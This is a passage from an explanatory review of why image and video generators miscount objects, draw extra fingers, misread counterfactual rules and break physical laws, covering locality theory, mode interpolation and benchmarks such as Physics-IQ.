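Every model scored lower at each successive level. The drop from the first level to the second can't come from a failure to work out the result, because the prompt states it. The scoring exaggerates the drop somewhat, especially for weak models, because a model gets zero for both counterfactual pictures if its factual picture scores below 0.5.

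BAGEL-CoT is a version of BAGEL that reasons before it draws. It scored higher than BAGEL at all three levels, not just the third, so its reasoning probably helps with more than deducing the effects of a new law.

Lei and colleagues also ran three experiments on the ten open models to separate reasoning from the difficulty of drawing unusual things.

- *Following rules*: The models had to apply 33 rules to simple symbols, which are easy to draw. Some prompts used the true rule and others changed it, for example by making gravity point left. The models scored 0.19–0.61 with the true rules and 0.07–0.53 with the changed ones.
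- *Combining things*: The prompts needed no reasoning but asked for pairs of things that rarely appear together. The models scored 0.80–0.90 on these and 0.92–0.99 on common pairs.
- *Avoiding familiar names*: The researchers took the explicit counterfactual prompts and replaced the name of the main object or property with a description. Scores rose by 0.01–0.09, which suggests that the names themselves prompt the generator to draw the usual thing.

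Lei and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is reasoning with rules rather than combining visual elements. The scores support this only roughly, because the experiments used different items and standards. The scores also fit the comparison with the turkey poorly. The turkey is right until the farmer's behaviour changes, whereas these models already did badly with the true rules. Changing the rules lowered their scores by at most 0.12, and four of the ten models lost no more than 0.02, so strong expectations about the world can't explain most of their poor performance. The open models seem to have trouble turning any stated rule into a picture of its consequences.

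These three experiments did not include the commercial models, so the reason for their smaller drop remains unknown. The judges' agreement with people on the counterfactual pictures was moderate, between 0.58 and 0.70. That is high enough to trust the large gap between Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2-dev, but not the ranking of models with similar scores.

### Relations and attribute binding

Attribute binding means giving each property to the right object. A prompt for three ginger kittens and two grey ones tests both binding and counting, because a generator can draw five kittens and still get the colours wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues found such errors in NumBench, so they score each kind of object separately. If a prompt asks for three cats and two dogs and the picture shows five cats, the total is right, but the score is 1 − ½(2/3 + 1) = 1/6, where 2/3 and 1 are the relative errors in the numbers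 of cats and dogs.

In recent tests, however, models made fewer errors in binding and grouping than in number. They had to group the objects in the arithmetic pictures by colour, type, position or container. GPT-Image-1 got the numbers right in 27.0% of its pictures and both the numbers and the grouping right in 21.3%, so its grouping was right in about 79% of the pictures with correct numbers. Wang and colleagues classified errors by hand in pictures from four models and found a wrong number in 90.4% of the faulty pictures and incorrect grouping in 16.8%.

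A comparison of four commercial systems by Abdoli and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Its prompts describe real photographs in detail, often with several objects, colours and positions. Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3. Both lost points mainly for miscounted objects and broken geometry, rather than for wrong spatial relations or misplaced attributes, which were scored separately. The results cover only 48 prompts and depend on AI judges, so they are better evidence of which faults are most common than of small differences in score.

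Image generators still get spatial relations wrong. *Science and Technology Daily* lists confusion between left and right, above and below, and front and back among their frequent failures. The results for unusual pairs also suggest that a relation is harder to draw when the objects rarely occur together. An average over ordinary scenes can therefore overstate how well a generator draws relations in general.

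### Bicycles and function

A picture of a machine can have the right parts in plausible places and still show something that would not work. *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"* describes the errors that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, found in April 2026 in a labelled bicycle drawn by ChatGPT's new image system. The label "seat stay", which is a tube in the frame, pointed to the rear brake. "Rear brake" pointed to the large gear on the back wheel, and the label for a spoke pointed to empty space.

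Marcus suspects that the system combined two designs, since modern disc brakes sit near that gear but the bicycle pictured had an older kind of brake. Because the internet has hundreds of labelled bicycles to imitate, he also asked for something rarer, an unusually tall tandem with a rack and panniers. In the resulting image, the rear derailleur, which moves the chain between gears, was inside the back wheel. One handlebar was shaped like a saddle, and the "rear brake" was part of the luggage rack. In *ChatGPT doesn't know its whisk from its elbow*, he gives a medical illustration as another example of poor functional understanding.

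Marcus made a more general claim in an earlier essay about a Midjourney picture of a man with a unicorn. The unicorn's horn passes through the man's head without hurting him, one of his arms seems to run through the animal, and his left hand has six fingers. Marcus argues that current systems are good at local coherence, the fit between neighbouring words or pixels, but do not make the whole fit an overall understanding of the world. The bicycle is an example, because each part looks convincing and the errors lie in how the parts connect and what they do.

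Many people cannot draw a working bicycle either, as the psychologist Rebecca Lawson found in 2006, and Marcus concedes that the average person could not complete his tandem task. He says racers and mechanics would see the mistakes at once, but they are experts. Cameron Buckner's warning against judging other minds by an inflated picture of human ability applies here. If ordinary people also misplace the parts, a generator that does so may still understand bicycles as well as they do.

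The fact that people also draw bicycles badly doesn't excuse all of the generators' errors. Somebody who has forgotten where the chain goes still knows that a label should point to something and that a saddle is for sitting on. The unicorn picture requires no mechanical knowledge, and few people would draw a horn going through a man's head and leave him unhurt. Lawson's result concerns drawing, and people who draw a bicycle badly may still know how to ride one or notice that its chain has come off. A failed drawing is therefore weak evidence about what a person understands, and the same caution applies to a generator.

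Marcus's examples are single pictures, so they don't show how often the errors occur or whether a slightly different prompt would prevent them. A fairer test would use objects whose workings almost everyone understands, such as scissors or a door with hinges, and collect many drawings of each from both people and generators.

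## What makes a generator draw the wrong number of fingers?

Outsiders can rarely inspect the networks in commercial image generators, so the causes of their errors are hard to trace. Small diffusion models are easier to study. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derived formulas that predict the individual pictures such models produce, including clothes with too many sleeves or legs. Their theory starts from the observation that a diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly could only reproduce its training images. Anything new in an actual model's output, good or bad, therefore comes from failing to meet that objective perfectly.

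### Why a perfect model would only copy

During training, a program mixes each picture with random noise:

x = a·y + σ·(random noise)

Here *y* is the training picture as a list of pixel values and *x* is the noisy result. The number *a* falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise), and σ² = 1 − a² is the variance of the noise.

The score of a noisy picture is the direction in which a small change to its pixels would increase its probability fastest. Formally, it is the gradient of log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of noisy pictures at that noise level. A network that estimates the noise also estimates the score, because the score equals the expected noise divided by −σ. Each denoising step therefore moves the pixels slightly in the direction of the score.

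For a finite set of training pictures, the score has an exact formula:

s(x) = (1/σ²) × Σ_i w_i × (a·y_i − x)

w_i = exp(−D_i / 2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−D_j / 2σ²)

Here, y_i is the *i*-th training picture, and D_i is the squared distance between *x* and a·y_i, summed over all pixels. The weight w_i is the probability that *x* is a noisy version of y_i, and Σ means a sum over all training pictures. Each training picture therefore pulls *x* towards itself, with the closest ones pulling most strongly.

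Suppose there are only two training pictures, at squared distances of 2 and 6. When σ² is 0.8, their weights are 92% and 8%. When σ² falls to 0.25, the same distances give the closer picture more than 99.9% of the weight. The pull also brings *x* nearer to that picture, which raises its weight further. By the end, *x* is an exact copy of one training picture.

If every hand in its training set had five fingers, a model like this would always draw five by copying whole hands, without having any concept of number.

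### How locality and equivariance produce mosaics

A convolutional network cannot compute the exact score, for two reasons. First, its output at each pixel depends only on a limited region around that pixel (locality). Second, it applies the same filters at every position, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (translation equivariance), and the network has no information about where in the picture a pixel lies.

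Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible estimate of the score under each restriction. With equivariance alone, the model could only reproduce training pictures shifted to new positions. Locality makes a much larger difference, because every pixel *k* now has its own set of weights:

s_k(x) = (1/σ²) × Σ_i w_i,k × (a·y_i,k − x_k)

w_i,k = exp(−D_i,k / 2σ²) / Σ_j exp(−D_j,k / 2σ²)

x_k and y_i,k are the values of pixel *k* in the noisy picture and in the *i*-th training picture. The only real change is that the distance D_i,k covers only a small square patch around pixel *k*, whereas D_i covered the whole picture. Two distant pixels can therefore end up matching different training pictures.

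When both restrictions apply, the sum runs over every patch in every training picture, so a patch from the left of one photograph can appear on the right of the new one. Kamb and Ganguli call this version the equivariant local score machine. They also adjust it for the edges of the picture, because most networks fill the space beyond the edge with zeros, which indicate how close a pixel is to the border. After this adjustment, a corner of the new picture can be based only on corners of training pictures.

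The result is a mosaic of training patches. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the process settles, every pixel takes the value of the central pixel in the training patch that best matches its surroundings. Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3×3 pixels. A perfect model could produce only those two pictures, but the local version can produce any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3×3 square around it, such as broad black and white stripes. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

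### How well the theory predicts trained networks

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of small convolutional network on four sets of small pictures. In the ResNet, each output pixel can depend on at most a 17×17 region. The U-Net shrinks the picture in stages and enlarges it again, so an output pixel can depend on the whole picture. They then gave each network and the theory's formulas the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures.

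The table gives the median r² over 100 pictures. r² is the share of the variation in pixel values that the prediction accounts for, and 1 is a perfect match. For comparison, the table includes the exact score, which always produces a copy of a training picture.

| Training set | ResNet: local theory | ResNet: exact score | U-Net: local theory | U-Net: exact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
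| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The medians of 0.94 to 0.96 are all for the ResNet. The exact score reaches an r² of 0.80 on the U-Net's images of clothes, so a high r² is fairly easy to achieve on some of these pictures. CIFAR-10 provides better evidence, because the exact score does badly there and the local theory does not.

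These are also the results for 150 denoising steps. With 20 steps, the ResNet's medians were 0.90 to 0.94 and the U-Net's were 0.81 to 0.91. Kamb and Ganguli cannot explain the difference.

The U-Net trained on faces is an exception to equivariance. A version of the theory in which patches can only come from the same position predicts its pictures better than the equivariant version does, with an r² of 0.90 compared with 0.85. Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every CelebA picture, and a network that can use the whole picture can infer each pixel's position.

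The theory does not predict the patch size, which changes during denoising. Kamb and Ganguli chose it at each step by finding the size that best matched the trained network's estimates. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) also treats the patch size as an input to the theory. But this is only one number per step, and the formulas then predict thousands of pixel values.

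### Trousers with three legs and mittens with two thumbs

The networks trained on clothes sometimes drew trousers with three legs, tops with three sleeves and shoes with two toes. The formulas often produced the same faults from the same starting noise, so Kamb and Ganguli could trace their cause. The best-fitting patches start large and shrink as denoising proceeds. They are less than about five pixels wide in roughly the last third, and only three in the final steps. At that stage, whether a trouser leg forms in one place can't depend on how many are forming elsewhere.

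A toy case shows how this produces the wrong number of fingers. Suppose every training picture shows a mitten with one thumb, on the left in half the pictures and on the right in the other half. Let *L* and *R* be the values at the left and right thumb positions, with +1 for a thumb and −1 for no thumb. The training pictures are then (*L*, *R*) = (+1, −1) and (−1, +1).

With the exact score, the weight of the mitten with a left thumb is

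w_left = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a(L − R) / σ²))

The weight depends only on the difference between the two sides. The side with the higher value in the starting noise gets the thumb, and the other side never does. If the patches are too small to include both sides, the formula for the left side becomes

w_left = 1 / (1 + exp(−2aL / σ²))

*R* has disappeared. A thumb now forms on the left whenever *L* starts above zero, and the same rule applies separately on the right.

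| Starting noise (L, R) | Exact score | Local score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, −0.3 | Left thumb | Left thumb |
| −0.3, 0.8 | Right thumb | Right thumb |
| 0.8, 0.3 | Left thumb | Two thumbs |
| −0.2, −0.9 | Left thumb | No thumb |

Random noise is above zero half the time on each side, so a quarter of the mittens have two thumbs, a quarter have none, and half have one. Each side of every mitten looks like a side of some training mitten, and the average number of thumbs is exactly right, so the only error is in how the two sides are combined.

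Real networks should do better than this, because their early steps use larger patches. If those steps settled which side the thumb is on in three-quarters of the pictures, only one picture in sixteen would have two thumbs. On this account, the errors come from features that are still unsettled when the patches become small.

### Interpolation between modes

Another explanation for wrong counts does not depend on locality. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* that diffusion models sometimes produce samples from the empty space between two modes, which are regions where data are concentrated, such as clusters of similar pictures.

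In their simplest experiment, they trained a diffusion model on single numbers instead of pictures. The 50,000 training numbers were clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. The model produced mostly numbers near those values, but also a few in between, such as 1.5, which never occurred in training. These in-between numbers became rarer with more training data or more denoising steps. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 also made them rarer between the second and third clusters. In a second experiment, with 25 clusters in a square grid, the in-between samples lay only between clusters that were nearest neighbours.

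The stray values appear because the network learns a score that is too smooth. When little noise is left, a value just below 1.5 should move down to 1 and a value just above it should move up to 2, so the correct score jumps abruptly at 1.5. The network's estimate passes gradually through zero there, so a sample that lands near 1.5 barely moves and can stay there. Aithal and colleagues confirmed this by generating samples with the correct score instead of the network's estimate, and the stray values disappeared.

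They then trained a model on pictures divided into three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half. No training picture had two of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated pictures did. Averaging the pixels of two training pictures would produce faint, overlapping shapes, so Aithal and colleagues looked for interpolation in the network's internal activity. In a two-dimensional map of that activity, pictures with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom. However, they made the map with t-SNE, which can distort distances when it reduces many dimensions to two. Locality could also explain the extra square, in the same way as the second thumb.

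For a more realistic test, they trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a plain white background. Some of the generated hands had missing fingers, and others had six to eight. Of the generated pictures they labelled manually, 88 had five fingers and 40 had more or fewer. A generator can therefore get fingers wrong even when it has learned from clear pictures, without the small or partly hidden hands that are commonly blamed for such errors.

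It is less certain that interpolation caused these errors. Every training hand had five fingers, so the model had no four-fingered and six-fingered modes to mix. It would have to mix poses, for example by combining a finger in one position with the same finger in another. Nobody knows the correct score for real hands, so researchers cannot repeat the test that settled this question for single numbers.

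Aithal and colleagues have some indirect evidence. At each step, a diffusion model's noise estimate implies a prediction of the finished picture. For stray samples, this prediction keeps changing late in the process, as expected if those samples lie where the score is steep. For pictures of shapes, discarding those whose predictions varied most removed 95% of the impossible ones and kept 95% of the valid ones. For hands, it removed 80% of the faulty pictures and kept 81% of the good ones.

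*Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that increasing the number of denoising steps from 25 to 100 reduced wrong counts in simple synthetic pictures but often failed to do so for hands. Using too few steps is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of extra fingers. The study also found only a weak correlation between counting errors and the usual measures of picture quality, so a generator can improve on those measures without drawing the right number of fingers more often.

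### Generators trained on a fixed number of objects

Generators older than diffusion models also produced wrong counts. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models* (2018), Zhao, Ren and colleagues studied two earlier types of generator. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress pictures into a short code and rebuild them from it.

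Zhao and colleagues trained these generators on at least 100,000 pictures that all contained the same number of objects, in varying colours and positions. The generators still did not learn the number exactly. After training on six dots, they produced between four and nine. After training on three solid objects, such as cubes and spheres, they typically produced between two and five.

The generators' dot counts were centred on the correct number, with a slight bias towards too many, and they spread more widely for larger numbers. Monkeys show a similar pattern when judging whether two pictures contain the same number of items. This resemblance doesn't establish that the generators had learned something like an approximate sense of number, because the mittens show that an average can be right without any variable for number. The relevant evidence is the width of the spread. If dots appeared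 independently at random, averaging six per picture, about a quarter of the pictures would have fewer than four or more than nine. The generators seem to have stayed within that range more often, so the dots were probably not fully independent. The rule against overlapping dots could account for part of this.

Locality cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in fully connected networks, in which every output can depend on every input. Even a network with access to the whole picture may learn only a rough version of a rule that holds without exception in its training data.

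They also found that the generators interpolated between nearby values. When the training pictures contained either two or four objects, the generators most often produced three. When the pictures contained two or ten, the generators behaved as if they had learned each number separately. Similarly, after training on discs that were either 30% or 40% red, the most common output was 35% red, while 30% and 90% remained separate. Aithal and colleagues later found that diffusion models also interpolate mainly between neighbouring modes. Averaging is a strange way to generalise about number, however, because someone who had seen only pairs and groups of four would be more likely to guess that the objects come in even numbers.

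### Does locality come from the network or from the pictures?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the design of convolutional networks. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that it comes from the training pictures. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, while distant ones are only weakly related, so nearby pixels are the most useful for removing noise. Lukoianov and colleagues calculated the best linear denoiser, which estimates each clean pixel as a weighted sum of all the noisy ones. Nothing in its design favours nearby pixels, but it relied on them much as trained networks do. For specialised sets of pictures, it relied on a very different pattern of pixels. Formulas based on these correlations matched a trained model's score better than earlier hand-designed formulas did.

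The disagreement affects how to fix the errors. A design with connections across the whole picture should remove locality if the architecture causes it, but such a network may still learn to rely mostly on nearby pixels if the cause is the data.

Levine and Weiss (2026) conclude in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* that neither explanation is enough on its own. They trained several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces and varied the number of pooling layers, which shrink the picture. More pooling layers let each output pixel depend on a larger region. The network mostly copied training faces with four pooling layers, produced realistic new faces with three, the usual number, and produced badly distorted faces with two. Because the training data stayed the same, data alone cannot explain these differences.

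The size of the region does not fully explain the results either. A version with three pooling layers but fewer channels (fewer numbers stored at each position) produced blurred faces, although its region was as large as the standard version's. Levine and Weiss also trained a simple network that was not restricted to local regions. It copied the training faces when its narrowest layer had 1,000 units, one for every face, but produced new faces when that layer had 500 or 100. Locality is therefore only one of the restrictions that can prevent copying.

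### What attention changes

Most large image generators contain attention layers, which pass information directly between distant parts of the picture, violating the theory's main assumption. Kamb and Ganguli compared their formulas with a publicly available U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10. The median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.90 for their own U-Net without attention and 0.48 for the exact score. The two U-Nets came from different sources, so attention may not account for the whole drop.

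The pictures fell into three groups. Some made no sense and closely matched the theory's prediction. Others showed a recognisable object but looked little like the prediction. In the largest group, the network produced a coherent object that still strongly resembled the predicted mosaic of patches. It often did this by separating a foreground object from its surroundings and smoothing the background. In these pictures, attention seems to reorganise the mosaic rather than replace it.

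Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of attention directly in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*, using a task much like the mittens. Their training pictures had 4×4 pixels, divided into four blocks. Each picture followed one of three rules for pairing four colours, such as red with green and yellow with blue, and every block contained one of the pairs that rule allowed. A block of red and green is valid on its own, but it cannot appear in the same picture as a block of red and blue.

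| Model | Pictures that followed one rule throughout |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 5.38% |
| Convolutional network | 10.88% |
| The same network with one attention layer | 64.03% |

Without attention, the network could process only one block at a time and did little better than chance. Adding one attention layer made the blocks agree far more often, but more than a third of the pictures still broke the rule. The pictures are tiny and the task is artificial, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often a large generator would fail.

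Attention also does not guarantee that a network uses distant information. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) restricted every self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion to a 13×13 window, and the pictures remained coherent. The layers had evidently relied mostly on nearby positions. But some layers work on a much smaller version of the picture, where a 13×13 window can cover most of the scene, so the experiment does not show that distant information is unnecessary. It also assessed general quality, not the number of fingers. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) found that attention patterns in diffusion transformers, which consist mainly of attention layers, were similar from one picture to another, so they seem to be partly fixed by training.

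### Which errors of large generators can this explain?

Some locality remains in large models. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) measured how much the score at one pixel of SDXL, a large open generator, changes when other pixels change. The influence came mainly from nearby pixels, especially when little noise was left, which is also when Kamb and Ganguli's small models are most local.

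Locality can also help a generator draw the right number of objects. The same study trained models on simple scenes in which the input specified where each object should go. The model that could draw more objects than it had seen in training responded mainly to nearby instructions at each position, even at high noise, unlike the models that failed. If each object depends only on its own instruction, adding an instruction adds an object. Drawing parts independently leads to wrong counts only when nothing else determines how many there should be.

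The theory fits extra and missing fingers better than it fits any other error. A hand with six fingers can look right in every small region. Attention should make such errors rarer, and the leading commercial generators use it, but they also have far more training data and parameters than the small models. No experiment has shown which of these differences improved the hands they draw.

The theory only partly accounts for failures to draw a requested number of objects. When asked for 13 eggs, Doubao drew anywhere from 9 to 18, so its errors fell on both sides of the right number, much like the dots in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Weak coordination between distant parts of the picture would produce that kind of spread. But Kamb and Ganguli's models received at most a category label, not a written request, so the theory doesn't distinguish between failing to turn the word "thirteen"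 into a plan for the picture and failing to carry out that plan.

Marcus's bicycle also resembles a mosaic, because its parts are convincing but wrongly connected. But a generator could make the same mistake because it has learned nothing about what brakes and gears do, and better coordination between distant pixels would not correct that.

The clock errors are harder to explain by locality. In many of Cazzaniga's pictures, all three clocks wrongly showed 10:10, so distant parts of the picture matched. These errors reflect what is most common in the training pictures, as does an apple that falls when the prompt says gravity pulls upwards. The falling apple is consistent both locally and across the whole picture, and it is wrong only because it contradicts the prompt.

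## Do video generators learn objects and physical laws?

An image generator that draws a falling apple when the prompt says gravity pulls upwards has learned what apples usually do. Still pictures can't show whether the generator has learned anything like a law of gravity, because they contain no speeds or timing. Video contains both, so video generators allow a more direct test of whether models learn that objects persist over time and that one event causes another.

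### The world-simulator claim

A world model learns to predict how an environment will change, originally so that a program could plan its actions. In 2024, OpenAI applied the idea to video generation in its technical report on the generator Sora, titled "Video Generation Models as World Simulators". According to *A Survey* (2025), a review of world models for robots, the report emphasises video generators' potential to simulate the physical world.

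The argument for this claim is that a ball's next position depends on its speed, gravity and what it hits, so a model that predicts video well must have learned how these work. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) contrast this view with the view that video models are sophisticated pixel predictors that achieve realism without understanding physics.

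The argument works only for a model that predicts well in every situation. But training tests a model only on the training videos, which it can predict well by reproducing how similar scenes continued, just as a classifier can recognise most cows by the grass around them. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) adds that a generated apple may fall because of the text prompt rather than because the model has learned how things move.

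### A ball outside the training range

Outsiders don't know what videos a commercial generator was trained on, so they can't tell whether it has learned a physical law or is reproducing a memorized clip. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided this problem by training their own video diffusion models on simulated videos. Only the component that compresses the videos was pretrained. The models received no text, so a prompt could not reveal the answer.

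Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball moving sideways as it fell. Each model received the first three of 32 frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest. A program then located the balls in every generated frame, calculated their velocities and averaged the difference from the correct values.

A physical law is a fixed rule for getting from one state of the scene to the next:

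z(t + 1) = z(t) + δ × F(z(t))

Here, *z* contains the positions and velocities, δ is the time between frames, and F is the law. For a ball at constant speed, the rule only adds the same distance to its position at every frame. A model that had learned this rule could apply it at any speed.

Kang and colleagues tested the models on speeds and sizes inside and outside the training range. For constant motion, a model with 310 million parameters trained on three million videos had an error of 0.012 inside the range. This was almost perfect, since the measuring program had an error of 0.010. Outside the range, the model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A smaller model's error there was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with three million.

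The mistakes were systematic. In one experiment, the training balls moved at speeds between 2.5 and 4, and the test balls were slower. A model trained only on balls moving to the right made the slow balls move too fast. When Kang and colleagues added mirror images of the training videos, some slow balls that started moving right suddenly reversed, although there was nothing for them to hit. The model had probably matched the ball to a mirrored training video and continued that video.

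In another experiment, the training speeds were either very low or very high. Given a ball at a medium speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down until it resembled the training balls. With a narrower gap between the two ranges, it mostly got the intermediate speeds right. Similarly, in collisions, errors were small for combinations of speeds surrounded by training examples and large beyond them. The image generators studied by Zhao and colleagues also filled small gaps between training values but not large ones.

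Kang and colleagues put pairs of attributes in conflict to find out which ones make a training video count as similar to a new one. They trained a model on videos of red balls and blue squares, then gave it frames of a blue ball to continue. The ball immediately turned into a blue square. In all 1,400 tests of this kind, the model kept the colour and changed the shape. Across tests of other pairs, the model was most likely to keep colour, followed by size, velocity and shape.

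The model may favour colour over shape because changing an object's colour alters all its pixels, whereas a ball and a square of similar size differ mainly at the corners. If so, the model is matching images by how many pixels agree, which is a poor substitute for the concept of an object. Few people would expect a ball to become a square because it is blue, though Kang and colleagues did not test people.

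The attention layers in these models connect every part of a clip with every other part, so locality doesn't obviously explain these errors. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning a general law. It is weaker evidence about what a generator trained on millions of varied videos has learned, because the models in the experiment were small by commercial standards and were trained only on flat shapes.

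### New combinations of familiar events

The same models did much better when a test combined familiar things in a new way. Kang and colleagues used scenes in which a red ball and four other kinds of object, chosen from eight, fell and collided. They reserved ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People judged whether each generated video looked physically wrong.

After training on six combinations, the largest model produced faulty videos for 67% of new combinations. That share fell to 18% with 30 training combinations and to 10% with 60. Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so the amount of data grew as well as its variety. Model size also mattered, since a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations had a fault rate of 24%.

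In a simpler test, some training videos showed a blue square moving while a red ball stayed still, and others showed the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. The model could then generate videos with both movements at once. In Hadley's terms, this is closest to weak systematicity, because each object did only what it had already done in training.

*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) later tested generalisation on a larger scale by training the open video generator Wan2.2 on up to a million clips of 100 kinds of visual puzzle, then testing it on 50 new kinds. In one puzzle, a dot has to collect a key in a maze and reach the door of the same colour. Performance on new kinds of puzzle rose with more training data, then levelled off well below human performance. More data also helped only up to a point in the earlier work with moving balls, but the tasks are too different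 for this to be a replication.

### Comparing generated videos with filmed experiments

Physics-IQ, the benchmark by Motamed and colleagues, tests generators trained on ordinary video. It contains 66 filmed experiments with solids, fluids, light, heat and magnets, such as a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck. Each was filmed twice from three angles. The test works as follows:

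1. The generator receives a description and the frame at the three-second mark, or several frames if it accepts them.
2. It generates the next five seconds.
3. A program marks where neighbouring frames differ, which shows where something is moving.
4. The program compares the generated video with the filmed one. Three measures cover where motion occurs, where and when it occurs, and where and how much. A fourth is the squared difference between pixels.

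Two takes of the same experiment never match exactly, so the agreement between them serves as the ceiling.

Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, checked the benchmark and found problems in more than half of the samples. Of the 198 test prompts, 69 were unclear or wrong, and 59 recordings contained motion unrelated to the experiment. They corrected both and introduced a score for each video:

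score = ¼ × [min(1, E_real / E_gen) + Σ min(1, O_gen / O_real)]

O_gen is the overlap between the motion in the generated video and the motion in the first take, and O_real is the same overlap between the two takes. E_gen and E_real are the corresponding pixel errors, and Σ adds up the three measures of motion. If a generated video overlaps by 0.3 where the second take overlaps by 0.6, that measure contributes half its maximum. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, for six models that each received a single frame.

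| Model | Original evaluation | Verified evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

All six models remain far below the ceiling of 100, but some of the gap has little to do with physics. Sora 2 improved most, largely because the new prompts reduced unwanted camera movement, which shifts every object in the picture. The original prompt for a rubber duck sitting on a table led Wan 2.2 to add a hand that touched the duck. The hand did not appear with the corrected prompt, which asked for only the described objects and actions.

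Sora 2's results also changed over time. A single run from October 2025 scored 40.6 with the original prompts and the corrected recordings. Runs in December 2025 and April 2026 scored about 16 under the same conditions. A commercial product's name is therefore not enough to identify what a benchmark tested.

Comparing a generated video with a recording can also lower its score for differences that break no law of physics, such as a domino that falls half a second late or a splash with a different shape.

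### Measuring physical relationships directly

In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure whether the quantities in a generated video fit a known law, which they can do without recordings. Their 40 tasks use relationships in which unknown scales cancel out. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed *u* reaches a height H = u²/4g and lands at a distance R = u²/g, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so H/R should be 1/4 whatever the speed of the ball or the size of the picture.

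Eight models each generated four videos per task from the same starting picture and prompt. A vision-language model first rated each video for visual consistency, for example whether objects persisted. This rating made up 15% of the score and the physical measurement 85%, but the measurement counted only if the rating was at least 80 out of 100. The table shows results for three of the models on some of the tasks.

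| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 | Wan2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 93.1 |
| Reflection of light | 96.2 | 49.8 | 0.0 |
| Pendulums with different masses | 80.4 | 72.6 | 35.6 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 22.7 |
| Collision of equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.8 |
| Water level as floating ice melts | 95.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with a stone in the ice | 15.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
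| Average over all 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 | 35.7 |

Free fall is the most informative case. Every video of it passed the consistency check, yet the average score across the eight models was only 26.6. The consistency rating contributes 12 to 15 points of that, so the physical measurements, scored by themselves, averaged about 14 to 17 out of 100. The test requires the distance fallen to grow with the square of the time, which would still be true in a slow-motion video. Falling objects are common in training videos, so a lack of examples is unlikely to explain the low scores.

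The measuring tools are probably not to blame either. When Gao and colleagues ran them on 480 animations designed to obey the laws, they scored 97.5 on average. But each task has its own scale for converting errors into points, so a model that scores 80 on pendulums and 30 on free fall is not necessarily that much better at pendulums.

Some of the failures also have no human results to compare them with. When ice containing a stone melts in water, the water level falls, because the stone displaces less water once it sinks. Many people would get this wrong, so failing to show it doesn't distinguish a generator from an ordinary person. But some models added an extra ball when they had to show two charged balls repelling each other, and that error does distinguish them from an ordinary person.

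The version of Wan2.2 trained on a million puzzle clips, one of the eight models, averaged 37.8, only about two points more than Wan2.2 without that training. *Apple-π* (2026) found a larger difference, 0.373 compared with 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of its 400 mechanics problems begins with a picture labelled with masses, speeds and other quantities. The extra training raised the score for reproducing those labels from 0.645 to 0.923, but the score for generating the motion only from 0.149 to 0.201. The score for drawing the scene at a later moment fell from 0.275 to 0.239. The model seems to have learned from the puzzles to follow instructions and read a picture more than to calculate what happens next.

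### Chains of cause and effect

*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open video generators on 50 simulated scenes in which one physical event sets off others, as when a ball hits the first in a row of dominoes. It measured overlap in motion much as Physics-IQ does.

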